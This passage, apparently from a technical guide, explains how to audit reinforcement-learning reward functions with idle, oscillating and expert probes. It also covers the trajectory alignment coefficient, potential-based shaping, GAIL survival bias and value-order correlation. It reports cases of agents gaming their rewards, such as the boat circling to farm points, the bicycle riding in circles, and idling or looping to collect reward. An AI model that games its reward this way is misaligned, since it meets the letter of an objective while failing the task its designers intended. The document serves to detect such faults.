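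The coefficient doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is. With five probes in a strict order, swapping any two neighbours gives 0.8, whether they are the expert and a near miss or two bad behaviours at the bottom of the list. It also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between returns. This makes it safe to use when their scale is arbitrary, but a tester still needs the totals to see which passes were close.

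Muslimani and colleagues tested how many behaviours a person needs to rank. They used 54 reward functions for their hunger-and-thirst task and compared coefficients from small sets of trajectories with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.795 for sets of 10, 0.828 for sets of 12 and 0.930 for sets of 25. These results are encouraging, but the task is a four-by-four grid, and the trajectories came from partly trained agents, sampled to cover low, medium and high performance. A dozen scripted probes might cover the possible behaviours less evenly.

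In their 2025 user study, practitioners who saw only the reward functions picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. That rose to 93% when they also had the coefficient, and to 95% when they had both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot. They also took less time on average, but those differences were not statistically significant, and the timings exclude the work of ranking the trajectories. The coefficient had an advantage in this study because the "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that the researchers used to judge the trained policies.

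The 2026 follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences by watching pairs of videos. Five participants saw the two returns for each pair, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts for the first group and 63% for the second (p = 0.042). Average workload was 4.07 without the coefficient and 2.81 with it. Participants who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights almost as often, an average of 44 times compared with 50.

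The groups were so small that the averages depend on one or two people. In the group without the coefficient, four participants' rewards produced no successful landings, and the fifth's produced successful landings 99% of the time. A high coefficient also doesn't guarantee a usable reward. One participant's reward had a coefficient of 0.68 and never led to a landing on the pad, while another's had 0.62 and succeeded every time. The preferences covered a limited set of videos, and a policy in training can reach behaviour that none of the videos showed.

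In the first study, most participants preferred to see the plot as well as the coefficient, and one explained that the plot showed exactly which trajectories the reward had ranked differently from the expert. Two liked the coefficient on its own least, because it gave too little detail. These comments suggest that a tester who reports a coefficient should print the list of failed pairs next to it.

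## Testing with an agent that does nothing

An idle agent makes no progress, so any reward it collects comes from something else. The reward may include a constant at every step, or it may depend on how the scene looks, whether or not anything in it changes. A progress model may also give higher scores as time passes, even while the robot holds still. Plotting cumulative reward helps to separate these causes. Scores that rise with time bend the curve upwards, while the other two causes usually give a straight line. A constant gives a line with the same slope from every starting state.

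### What a constant does to the totals

Suppose the reward at every step increases by a constant $c$. The return of an episode with $T$ steps becomes

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (r_t + c) = G + cT$$

and the gap between two behaviours A and B becomes

$$G'_A - G'_B = (G_A - G_B) + c\,(T_A - T_B)$$

If all episodes have the same length, the last term is zero and the best policy stays the same. But if the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

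The corridor with ten steps to the goal shows both effects. The reward is the change in position divided by 10, and the episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Suppose the corridor also has a trapdoor beside the first cell, and a third agent, the quitter, ends the episode by stepping into it immediately.

| Constant per step | Expert, 10 steps | Idler, 100 steps | Quitter, 1 step | Highest total |
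|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Expert |
| +0.05 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.05 | Idler |
| −0.2 | −1.0 | −20 | −0.2 | Quitter |

The idler scores higher than the expert once $c$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011, which is only a ninth of what the expert earns per step. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ helps a little, raising the threshold to about 0.018.

In the bottom row, the idler has by far the lowest total. A tester who compared the idler only with the expert would find nothing wrong, even though an agent does best under this reward by jumping down the trapdoor. The idle probe therefore detects a harmful constant only if the constant is positive. To cover the negative case, the tester also needs a probe that fails as quickly as possible. Freire and colleagues built their early-termination tests as a pair for the same reason.

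### Why comparisons of equal clips leave the constant undetermined

In preference learning, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels when the two clips being compared are equally long. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that collecting more of these comparisons therefore does not help to determine the constant. Their example is a grid task with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Changing the reward to +1 leaves every predicted preference the same but makes avoiding the goal the best policy. They report that in their own grid-world experiments where episodes could end early, the standard method performed catastrophically without a workaround.

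The constant then depends on implementation details. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero, so a step earns a positive reward if it is better than average. Standing still might therefore earn a positive reward if the recordings show clumsy behaviour, but a negative one if they show skilled behaviour. The constant was harmless in their work because they used episodes of fixed length, but it may not be if somebody reuses the reward in a task where episodes can end early.

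*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes a remedy that adds steps with zero reward after an episode ends. Suppose two clips last ten steps each, but in one the episode ends after four. That clip's other six steps earn exactly zero, so the constant adds $4c$ to its total and $10c$ to the other clip's. The difference between the totals then depends on $c$, so people's answers carry information about it. This presumably works only if some clips include an ending.

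The 2023 paper also explains why preference learning often works despite this problem. People may judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by the reward collected during the clip. In the grid task, two steps of standing still and two steps towards the goal both earn −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, but most people would surely choose the steps towards the goal. A reward fitted to such answers approximates the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. If the fit were perfect, an idle agent would lose reward whenever a better action was available, and the expert would earn the highest total at any episode length.

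In practice, fitted rewards have errors, and Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on the largest total reward available from a loop, a stretch of behaviour that starts and ends in the same state. Standing still is the shortest loop. If a single idle step earns a positive reward, the agent can repeat it until time runs out, and the idle probe measures the reward from doing so.

### Survival bias in imitation learning

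The two common rewards in GAIL, the imitation method built on a classifier, have the same problem. The classifier's output $D$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value here means that a step looks more like the expert's. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative and favours long episodes, which researchers call survival bias. The reward $\log D$ is never positive and favours short episodes, which is called termination bias.

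In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive version of the reward without any learning in the reward itself. They replaced the trained classifier with an untrained one that gave 0.5 for every step, so the reward was always about 0.69. They then used this reward, and no demonstrations, to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls into a bad pose. The agent scored around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent that had learned by copying the expert's actions. An idle probe would immediately show that a robot that merely stays upright collects as much of the constant reward as one that hops for the same time. Someone who judged the reward by the trained policy might have missed this and concluded that the reward had captured part of the task.

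The positive version failed on tasks where speed mattered. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

The artificial state that Kostrikov and colleagues add after the end of an episode is known as an absorbing state. If its learned reward is $r_a$ per step, the last step of the episode is worth

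$$R_T = r_T + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-T} r_a = r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 99 times $r_a$. When the classifier is untrained, the correction gives every behaviour the same discounted return, about 69, however soon its episode ends. Without the correction, a ten-step episode would earn about 6.6 and an endless one about 69. The researchers implemented the correction by giving the classifier an extra input that marks the absorbing state. They found that training was much less stable when they used the closed formula directly than when they let the algorithm learn the value step by step. With the correction, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

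The correction can fail when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes a grid task with four doors, where opening any door ends the episode but only the red one counts as success. All four doors lead to the same absorbing state, so if most of the return comes from being there, the agent has little reason to prefer the red one. In three tasks with multiple endings, agents trained with either the corrected method or the negative reward converged on poor policies. The experiments used only three random seeds and the researchers' own version of the correction, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. A tester should run a failing probe for each way the episode can end.

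Jena and colleagues preferred a "neutral" reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised this formula. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. The two positions are compatible because Jena and colleagues assumed a perfect classifier and compared complete trajectories in their theoretical argument, while the criticism is about the start of training.

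The idle probe can miss survival bias that only a moving probe would reveal. Jena and colleagues also consider a perfect classifier that gives a positive reward for each expert action and zero for anything else. An agent that stands still earns nothing and correctly ranks last. But an agent that follows the expert almost to the goal and then alternates between expert and non-expert actions earns more than the expert whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62.

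Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, tried a simpler adjustment, a penalty for bad endings. Their learned reward lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for the expert's steps. For a driving task, they added a final reward based on the expert's average, $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{term}} = \begin{cases} -\sigma_2\, \bar r & \text{if } r(s_T, a_T) < \sigma_3\, \bar r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

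The designers choose $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$. An episode receives the penalty if it ends in a situation unlike anything the expert did, such as a crash. The minus sign in the paper's definition of $\bar r$ appears to be an error, since the condition could never hold with it. Cars trained on a single human demonstration drove an average of 4,825 out of a possible 7,485 without a collision, compared with 795 for GAIL. The methods differed in other ways, so this comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed. The penalty doesn't change the rewards for ordinary steps, so a car could still get more reward by prolonging the drive.

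### Rewards that forgive standing still

A reward can favour idleness without any constant if it tolerates large errors. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MESSI*, trained a simulated humanoid to play soccer, partly with hand-written rewards. When the character runs without the ball, one term compares its velocity with the commanded one. For a character moving in the right direction, that term is essentially

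$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v^* - v)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded speed, $v$ the actual speed and $\sigma$ the tolerance. Suppose the command is 0.5 m/s and the character stands still. With a fixed tolerance of 1 m/s, it earns $e^{-0.125}$, or 88% of the maximum. Peng and colleagues instead set the tolerance to half the commanded speed, up to a limit of 1 m/s. Standing still then earns $e^{-2}$, or 14%, and the figure is the same for any commanded speed up to 2 m/s. At low speeds, another factor also withholds this reward if the character doesn't lift its feet.

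Their dribbling reward keeps the fixed tolerance. It adds at most 0.6 for having the ball 0.45 metres ahead, so a character that stands still behind a well-placed ball earns about 1.48 out of 1.6 when the command is 0.5 m/s. Perfect dribbling scores higher, but a dribbler with the ball equally well placed scores lower than the motionless character if its velocity is wrong by more than 0.5 m/s. When the command is 5 m/s, standing still earns almost nothing for velocity, so a tester who ran the idle probe only at high commanded speeds would miss the narrow margin at low ones.

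When Peng and colleagues trained the character to switch between skills, they also had to make sure it would not earn less reward by succeeding early than by taking longer. They cut successful episodes short, but the training algorithm adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

### When idling is the right behaviour

A high idle score is a fault only if the expected order places idling lower. About one command in ten for the soccer character's off-ball movement is to stand still, and then an idle probe should outrank a running one. Under that command, a drift of 0.1 m/s cuts the velocity factor to about 28%, and half of what remains depends on a balanced stance, so a character that freezes halfway through a stride doesn't earn the full reward. The tester should save the command with each run, because the correct score for a recording depends on the command.

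Idling is also correct once the task is complete, or when every available movement is dangerous. In a balancing task, the designers may want a constant reward for each step before a fall. In that case, the idle probe should score well if it keeps its balance and badly if it falls.

### Which variants to run

The simplest variant sends no action, as researchers have done with learned rewards for the Atari games Beam Rider and Breakout. The effect depends on the controls. Without input, a car might coast or a robot arm might drop under its own weight, so the tester should watch the run before calling it idle.

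A second variant uses a controller to hold the agent still in a chosen pose. Several poses are worth trying, including the expert's final one, because a model that has learned to recognise that pose might give a high score to a robot that adopts it beside an untouched object.

The third variant follows the expert for part of the task and then stops. Under the corridor reward that gives the agent's position divided by 10 at every step, an agent that stays in the first cell earns nothing, so the ordinary idle probe does not reveal the fault. An agent that walks to cell 5 and stays there earns 1.5 on the way and 47.5 while waiting, for a total of 49. The expert earns 5.5 if the episode ends at the goal. Repeating the probe with different stopping points shows where waiting starts to earn more than finishing.

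A recording of a motionless robot is a better test than a single video frame repeated to imitate a stop. Real cameras produce slightly different images even when nothing moves, so a reward model that compares successive frames may react to the repeated frames being identical.

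## Testing with an agent that moves back and forth

Standing still is the shortest possible loop, and the oscillating probe repeats a longer one, such as moving a robot arm ten centimetres to the left and back. The loop reward is the total reward for one cycle. If it is positive, an agent can keep collecting it until the episode ends.

The tester can read the loop reward from the cumulative reward curve. If a cycle takes $p$ steps and begins after $k$ steps, then

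$$L = S_{k+p} - S_k$$

A constant $c$ in the learned reward adds $pc$ to $L$. To remove it, the tester runs an idle probe for $p$ steps from the same starting point and subtracts its total reward from $L$, which leaves the reward for moving.

### Two agents that went in circles

The two best-known cases come from hand-written rewards. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each circle led towards the goal, so the agent could keep collecting reward without reaching it.

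Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to four states in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and the step into the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for every ordinary step in the right direction. A step forward then has a reward of 2 and a step back has a reward of −1, so an agent that goes forward and back receives a total of 1.

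Ranking agents by total reward could miss this fault. From the first state, an expert earns 106 in four steps and an agent that oscillates for 84 steps earns 42, which is the expected order. But an agent that oscillates for 80 steps and then walks to the goal earns 146, more than the expert. The tester should therefore check the reward for the loop itself, or add a probe that loops for a while and then finishes the task.

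OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well they raced. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. A probe that moved back and forth near the starting line would probably have missed the problem, because the loop earns points only in the right place and with the right timing.

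DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. It says the circling happened because this reward was not "potential-based".

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add shaping rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

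$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term on the right shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a terminal state with potential 0. In either case, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends only on the start. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

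Klassen's slides give the proof for individual decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

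This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Every action in $s$ has the same $\Phi(s)$ subtracted from its value, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The value of any policy shifts by the same amount, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

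In Klassen's row of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 keep the bonus of 3 for a step forward but subtract 3 for a step back. The loop's total reward is now −2, the ordinary penalty for two steps. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a simulated navigation task, has a similar safeguard. Its distance reward is proportional to the change in distance from the goal, so moving away subtracts as much reward as moving the same distance closer adds.

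The theorem is about a term added to another reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such a term makes the same updates as one without the term that starts with different value estimates. The term gives learning a head start but doesn't define a task. If a learned reward consisted only of this term, every policy would have the same return in an endless episode, and the agent would have no reason to finish.

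### The loop-neutrality theorem

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a progress reward without a discount factor. The paper trains agents on tasks with a series of images, such as reading the text on each one and later identifying the image that contained a certain word. Each task is a graph of subgoals, and a program with access to the answers checks which subgoals the agent has supported with evidence. The potential is roughly the share of subgoals verified so far, with some extra credit for retrieving stored records. Each step earns the change in potential, minus a penalty for an error. A program computes the scores, so the reward is not learned, but the paper's theorem applies to any reward computed from the scores before and after a step.

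Let $F(x, y)$ be the reward for a step that takes the score from $x$ to $y$, where scores lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues call $F$ loop-neutral if the rewards add up to zero over every sequence of scores that returns to its starting value. The theorem states that $F$ is loop-neutral if and only if there is a function $h$ such that

$$F(x, y) = h(y) - h(x)$$

One direction is easy. If $F$ has this form, the sum over a loop telescopes to $h(x_0) - h(x_0) = 0$.

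For the other direction, suppose that $F$ is loop-neutral and define $h(x) = F(0, x)$. The loop from 0 to $x$ and back to 0 must earn nothing, so $F(x, 0) = -h(x)$. Now take the loop from 0 to $x$, then to $y$, then back to 0:

$$h(x) + F(x, y) - h(y) = 0$$

Rearranging gives the required form.

The function $h$ can be anything. Chen and colleagues choose $h(x) = x$, but $h(x) = -x$ is also loop-neutral and rewards the agent for undoing its work. An oscillating probe can't distinguish the two, so the tester still needs an expert.

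The theorem also rules out using the score itself as the reward at every step, which Chen and colleagues call a cumulative reward. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals and lasts ten steps. One agent verifies nine subgoals immediately and then waits without answering, and another verifies one per step and finishes. The cumulative reward gives the first agent 9 and the second 5.5. Rewarding only the change in score gives them 0.9 and 1.

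To test whether this matters in training, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with equal budgets. On 500 test episodes, the version trained on changes in the score completed 25.8% with every subgoal verified, compared with 22.6% for the version trained on the score itself, a difference of 3.2 points (95% interval 1.0 to 5.6). On 200 further episodes, the rates were 15.5% and 12.0%.

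A version with no progress reward completed 23.8% of the 500 episodes, so using the score itself as a reward may have been worse than giving no reward for progress. That version also verified a slightly larger share of subgoals than the one trained on changes (54.1% against 51.8%). The interval comes from resampling test episodes and leaves out variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to rewarding the same evidence repeatedly, which is plausible, but completion rates alone can't confirm it.

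### Rewards that compare two frames

Many progress rewards don't have a separate score to subtract. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on pairs of frames from expert videos. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the network learns to predict $(v-u)/(T-1)$, which is negative when the pair is in reverse order. The agent's reward for each step is the network's output for the two successive frames.

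Liu and colleagues state that stalls, loops and steps backwards get lower or even negative rewards. The training encourages this but doesn't guarantee that the rewards around a loop sum to zero. In a 101-frame video, each step forward should earn 0.01 and each step back −0.01. If the network's output is 0.002 too high in both cases, the steps earn 0.012 and −0.008. A two-step loop then earns 0.004, and 300 loops earn 1.2, as much as the network gives the whole expert performance.

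A network can give forward and backward steps exactly opposite rewards and still reward an agent for going in circles. For example, suppose moving from A to B, from B to C or from C to A earns 0.01, and each reverse move loses 0.01. Going back and forth earns nothing overall, but going from A to B to C and back to A earns 0.03. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) develops the matching analogy with physics, in which potential shaping is a gradient. A force that keeps pushing round a loop, as a whirlpool does, cannot be the gradient of any potential.

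Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* task is meant to make the agent circle, so it deliberately rewards movement one way round and penalises movement the other way. At the same radius and speed, the rewards for moving back and forth add up to zero, while the agent keeps earning reward for full laps in the rewarded direction. Where circling would be a fault, the tester needs to run full laps in both directions as well as the back-and-forth movement.

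### Adding up the loop as training does

The tester should apply the discount factor when adding up the shaping terms around a loop. Suppose two states have potentials 0.8 and 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The shaping term for going from the lower to the higher is $0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.8 = 0.091$, and for coming back it is $0.99 \times 0.8 - 0.9 = -0.108$. The plain sum is −0.017, which looks like a small penalty for moving. Discounting the second step gives −0.0159, which equals the discounted total for standing still in the lower state for two steps.

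The table compares that loop with standing still, for four rewards based on the same scores.

| Reward at each step | Standing still, plain sum | Loop, plain sum | Standing still, discounted | Loop, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new score | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.592 | 1.692 |
| Change in score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Gains only | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shaping term with $\gamma = 0.99$ | −0.016 | −0.017 | −0.0159 | −0.0159 |

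The discrepancy is tiny over one loop but grows with time. In the ten-step corridor, let the potential be the agent's position divided by 10. Over 200 steps, the undiscounted sum of the shaping terms is −0.955 for an expert that walks to the goal and waits there, and 0 for an agent that never moves. An audit that used these sums would therefore reject a harmless shaping term. The discounted sums are 0.134 for the expert and 0 for the motionless agent, and the expert's sum approaches zero as the run gets longer.

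The plain change in score has the opposite problem. Its loop reward is zero without discounting but 0.001 with it, because the gain comes before the loss. Looping is still the worse choice, since repeating the loop forever earns about 0.05, whereas moving to the higher state and staying there earns 0.1. A tester who uses the training discount and compares the loop with alternatives like this one will reach the right conclusion in both cases.

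### Models with memory

A robot can return to an earlier position even though it has made progress on its task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer and later retracts after placing an object. The camera image is the same both times, but the hand is four steps from the end the first time and one step away the second. A model that receives single frames would learn something like the average, 2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames so that it can tell the two moments apart.

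With such a model, the first few cycles of an oscillating probe may get different scores from the rest because the history still includes frames from before the loop. If the movement repeats exactly, the inputs also repeat once the history contains only frames from the loop, and the tester can measure $L$ from that point. A recurrent network carries information forward from the whole episode, so its scores may never settle into a repeating pattern. The tester should then report $L$ for each cycle, because a loop reward that fades after two cycles is much less worrying than one that holds steady.

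Memory doesn't prevent the terms from cancelling. *Calculus on MDPs* also covers potentials that change with time, and their sum still telescopes. If the reward is the change in a score that drifts upwards from one pass to the next, each loop earns the drift. But if the score can't exceed 1, the loops can't earn more than 1 in total.

### Clipping and noise

Some training code replaces negative rewards with zero, which turns a change in score into a reward for gains only, like the corridor's reward D. The agent can then earn the same gain on every cycle. Noise makes this worse, because clipping keeps the upward errors and discards the downward ones. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, an agent that makes no progress earns an average of

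$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ \eta_{t+1} - \eta_t)\right] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

per step, where $\eta_t$ is the error at step $t$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, that comes to about 1.13 over 100 steps, more than the 1.0 for completing the task without noise. Without clipping, the errors cancel except for the first and last. The tester should log rewards before and after clipping, and run an idle probe at the same place to see how much of the total comes from noise alone.

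### Choosing the size, timing and place of the movement

The simplest oscillating probe alternates left and right commands, as researchers have done in Atari games, but it covers only one small loop. Varying the amplitude takes little effort and is worthwhile, because a movement of a few millimetres may disappear in the camera noise, while a wide swing may pass behind an obstacle and change the score for an unrelated reason.

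The period matters when a model does not receive every frame. If it receives every fourth frame and the arm completes a cycle in four steps, the arm is in the same position in each of those frames and appears motionless. A period of five steps avoids this. If something in the environment resets after a delay, as the targets in the boat race do, the tester should also try a period that matches the delay.

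The result can depend on where the agent moves back and forth. Under the corridor's reward A, which rewards the agent at every step based on its position, an agent moving between cells 0 and 1 earns 5.0 in 100 steps, just below the 5.5 for an expert whose episode ends at the goal. The same movement between cells 8 and 9 earns 81.8, including the walk there. Good places to try are just short of the goal and around any event likely to change the score. For a robot that has to move a cup, the tester might have it repeatedly pick the cup up and put it down.

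### What differencing repairs

If a learned reward is the score itself, using the change in score instead is often an easy fix. The agent then gets no reward for waiting in a high-scoring state, and any constant in the score cancels. Chen and colleagues also show that errors accumulate less. If each score is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the sum of the changes is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, while the sum of the scores over $T$ steps can be wrong by $T\varepsilon$. With errors of up to 0.05 over 100 steps, the limits are 0.1 and 5. These limits apply to a fixed recording, and individual steps can still get misleading rewards.

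Rewarding improvement in a score instead of the score itself may not make learning much faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two on a humanoid robot. Rewarding improvement made training converge only marginally sooner, although it also made training less sensitive to how the designers scaled the rewards.

Differencing also depends on the score returning to its old value when the agent returns to its old position. In the boat race, the points for each target are already the change in the total on the game's counter. That total never goes down, even when the boat returns to the same part of the lagoon, so subtracting one total from the next gives the same reward as before.

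Differencing also cannot correct a score that is wrong at the end of the episode. If a progress model gives 0.9 to a robot holding the wrong object, the robot still earns 0.9 minus the initial score. *Tev* (2026), which builds training environments for long computer tasks, sets conditions on the score itself. An untouched workspace and every probe designed to game the task must score 0, and only work that a separate strict checker accepts may score 1. The score must also fall when an agent destroys completed work. *Tev* can enforce these conditions because a program computes the score from the environment's hidden state. For a model that works from camera images, the tester has to check the conditions with recordings.

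## Testing with expert play

An expert should earn a lot of reward. Testing this matters because a reward that gives nothing to anyone would pass the idle and oscillating probes, where the agents should earn little. An expert probe can also help explain why a trained agent performs badly, and it can show whether the reward rises as the task advances.

### Is the reward or the training at fault?

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes the optimization verification test, a quick way to tell whether an agent performs poorly because of its reward or its training algorithm. The test applies to any system that scores candidates and searches for the one with the highest score. For example, a speech recogniser might output "I love robots" when the speaker said "I love machine learning". If the correct sentence has the higher score, the search failed to find it. Otherwise, the scoring function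 is wrong.

Ng's reinforcement learning example is a helicopter that has to land with its engine off. The designers write a reward $R(T)$ for a whole trajectory $T$. It might be −1,000 for a crash and a positive number for a safe landing, depending on how smooth the landing was and whether the helicopter came down in the right spot. After training, the helicopter lands more roughly than a human pilot does, so the developers score both trajectories and check whether

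$$R(T_{\text{human}}) > R(T_{\text{out}})$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the agent's trajectory. If the pilot scores higher, the reward ranks the two landings correctly, and the training algorithm has missed a trajectory that earns more. The developers should then work on the algorithm. If the pilot scores the same or lower, better training is unlikely to help, because the agent already does at least as well as the pilot by this measure. The developers should work on the reward.

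The pilot only has to be better than the agent, not perfect. For speech, Ng recommends repeating the comparison for many errors and counting the results. If 95% of the errors come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors. The equivalent for a robot is to compare the expert and the agent from many starting states. Ng's helicopter reward was hand-written, but the test also works for a learned reward because it uses only the pilot's and the agent's total rewards.

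The inference can fail, however, as it does with the corridor's reward D, which gives 0.1 for each step to the right and no penalty for steps to the left. An agent that has learned only to walk to cell 5 and stop scores 0.5, and the expert scores 1.0, so the test suggests that the training algorithm is at fault. But a better algorithm would discover that moving back and forth scores 5.4, and the agent's behaviour would get worse. The expert's higher score shows that the reward orders those two behaviours correctly, but other behaviours may still score higher than the expert.

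A low score for the expert can also mislead. Reward A depends on position, so an expert whose episode ends at the goal scores lower than an agent that hovers next to the goal and keeps collecting reward. The test suggests that the reward is at fault, but the developers could instead change how episodes end.

Sometimes the expert has an advantage over the agent. A pilot may see the ground more clearly than the helicopter's cameras show it, in which case no training algorithm could match the pilot's landing. A reward can also rank trajectories correctly but be hard to learn from. If a safe landing earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the pilot scores higher than an agent that never lands safely, but that agent gets no information about how to improve. Adding a shaping reward may then help more than changing the algorithm.

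In preference learning, the reward changes during training. The final version may rank the pilot's trajectory above the agent's even though an earlier version, which shaped most of the agent's habits, did not. Scoring both trajectories with copies of the reward saved at different stages would reveal this.

### Value-order correlation

An expert recording also shows whether a progress model's score rises as the task advances. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this called value-order correlation (VOC). In their method, Generative Value Learning, a general-purpose vision-language model estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each of 30 frames from a video. They had no true percentages to compare with these estimates, so they assumed that later frames of an expert recording are closer to completion.

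VOC is the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. With Spearman's version, $n$ frames and no tied scores, it is

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's place in time and its place when the frames are sorted by score. The result is 1 if the scores rise throughout and −1 if they fall throughout.

Suppose a robot picks up a cup, drops it in the fourth of six frames, picks it up again and puts it on a shelf. A good progress model might score the frames 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The second and third frames are each one place out of order and the fourth is two places out, so VOC is $1 - 36/210 \approx 0.83$. A model that ignores the images and adds 0.1 for every frame gets exactly 1, as does any other model whose score rises at every frame. As *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*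 (2026) points out, VOC can penalise a model for correctly predicting a drop in progress.

Ma and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments. When they gave the model frames in the right order, its scores rose steadily regardless of how good the performance was, and successful and failed recordings had much the same VOC.

Progress models trained on expert videos may learn to track elapsed time, because their training targets can depend on time alone. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the Robometer reward to predict $t/T$ for frame $t$ of an expert clip with $T$ frames, which is the fraction of the clip that has elapsed. They also trained it to choose the better of two trajectories, using failed executions among other data. Training on progress alone gave a VOC of 0.93 on robots and scenes outside the training data, but a correlation of only 0.31 with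 the correct ranking of failed, suboptimal and successful executions. Adding the comparisons and failures raised the ranking correlation to 0.64 but barely changed VOC, which was 0.94.

In another of their tests, the model with the higher VOC was worse at ranking. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned on the test's own tasks had a VOC of 0.73 and a ranking correlation of 0.10. Robometer without fine-tuning had 0.65 and 0.44. (Liang and colleagues calculate VOC with Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the scores come to a straight line, so their figures are not directly comparable with Spearman's.)

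Applying VOC to a cumulative reward curve makes the problem worse. A constant reward of 0.05 per step produces a curve that always rises, so its VOC is 1 for every behaviour, including standing still. Subtracting the idle probe's curve before computing VOC removes the constant.

A low VOC doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad either. Ma and colleagues found an average of −0.01 on DROID, a large collection of household robot recordings, but many of the low-scoring examples they looked at had poor camera angles or hidden objects. They also warn that the measure is less suited to tasks like wiping and stirring, whose frames have no single natural order.

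### Replays that separate progress from time

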